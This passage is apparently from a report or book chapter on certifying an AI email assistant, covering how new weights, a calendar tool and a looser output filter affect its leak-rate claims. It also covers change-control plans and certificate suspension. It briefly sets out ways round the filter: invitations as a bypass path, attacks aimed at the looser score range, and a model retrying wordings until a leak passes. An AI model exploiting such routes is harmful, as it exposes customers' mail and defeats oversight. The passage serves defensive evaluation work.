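The second change is a tool that lets the assistant edit a shared calendar. The weights are the same, but invitations are a possible way around the filter, so the laboratory has to trace that path first. It also has to repeat the ordinary emails, because the vendor describes the tool in the model's standing instructions, and this could affect replies unrelated to the calendar. The laboratory should spend most of the new attack hours trying to misuse the tool.

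The third change raises the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, as in the earlier example of configuration drift. If the laboratory kept the drafts and their scores from the original test, it doesn't need to generate new replies. Suppose 40 drafts contained leaks, and the filter scored 34 of them above 0.8 and the other six between 0.5 and 0.8. The old filter blocked all 40, but the new one would let six through. With six leaks in 29,956 replies, the laboratory could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the leak rate is below about 1 in 2,500. The assistant would lose its level 3 certificate, and the laboratory would know this within minutes.

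Even if no leaks had scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the laboratory would still need new attack hours, because an attacker who knows that the filter is looser can aim for that range. It would also need fresh emails if the vendor had used the old scores to pick the highest threshold that passed.

| Claim | New weights | New calendar tool | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never discloses one customer's mail to another | Repeat all tests | Repeat the ordinary emails; attack through the calendar | Rescore the stored drafts; repeat the attacks |
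| Vendor did not train on customer mail | Examine the new training records | Still holds | Still holds |
| Nothing can bypass the filter | Still holds if the server is unchanged | Trace the new path | Still holds, but the filter stops less |

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. Under its 2024 guidance on AI in devices, the manufacturer writes a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need one.

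The vendor of the email assistant could agree on a similar plan with its laboratory. The plan might let the vendor set the threshold anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6, if the laboratory had already tested the filter at 0.6. Under the plan, the vendor might also retrain the filter every month by the same method, as long as each new version passed a test on emails the vendor had never seen. New tools would stay outside the plan, because nobody can test a path that doesn't exist yet.

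Such plans suit medical devices because they usually have a narrow task. A program that looks for bleeding in brain scans can be retrained on more scans and tested against doctors' diagnoses. For an AI assistant, a plan to "improve helpfulness" would be too vague to test, and replacing the language model would probably be too large a change for any plan to cover.

Plans also need protection against repeated attempts, so the vendor should have to report every version of the filter that fails. The laboratory has to replace the hidden emails regularly, because the vendor learns a little about them from each result.

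Small changes can also add up. If each update may raise the leak rate by 10 per cent over the previous version, ten updates can raise it to about 2.6 times the original rate. Each new version should therefore be compared with the one the laboratory certified.

### When a certificate should lapse

A change outside the plan should automatically suspend the claims it affects. The public listing could show the current hashes and mark a claim as "not tested on this version" as soon as the relevant hash changes. This is better than waiting for the vendor to report the change, and buyers wouldn't have to treat the whole certificate as worthless because of one new tool. AAL-3 certification would work similarly.

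Automatic suspension could bring back the patch dilemma. Suppose somebody publishes an email that makes the assistant reveal other customers' letters. The vendor could block the attack the same day, but might hesitate if doing so would suspend its certificate for weeks.

For some urgent fixes, the scheme can avoid this. The vendor could leave the old filter in place and add a second one, with the server blocking a draft if either filter rejects it. The server would still block every draft that the old filter would have blocked, so the fix can't cause additional leaks. It might block too many harmless drafts, but that doesn't affect the claim about disclosure. The laboratory only has to check a few lines of server code and confirm that blocked drafts go to an employee. If the model could try again, it might find a wording that passes both filters.

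Retraining the model to resist an attack could weaken it elsewhere. The vendor could still release the retrained model at once if customers needed it, but the certificate should mark the behavioural claim as provisional and give a deadline for retesting.
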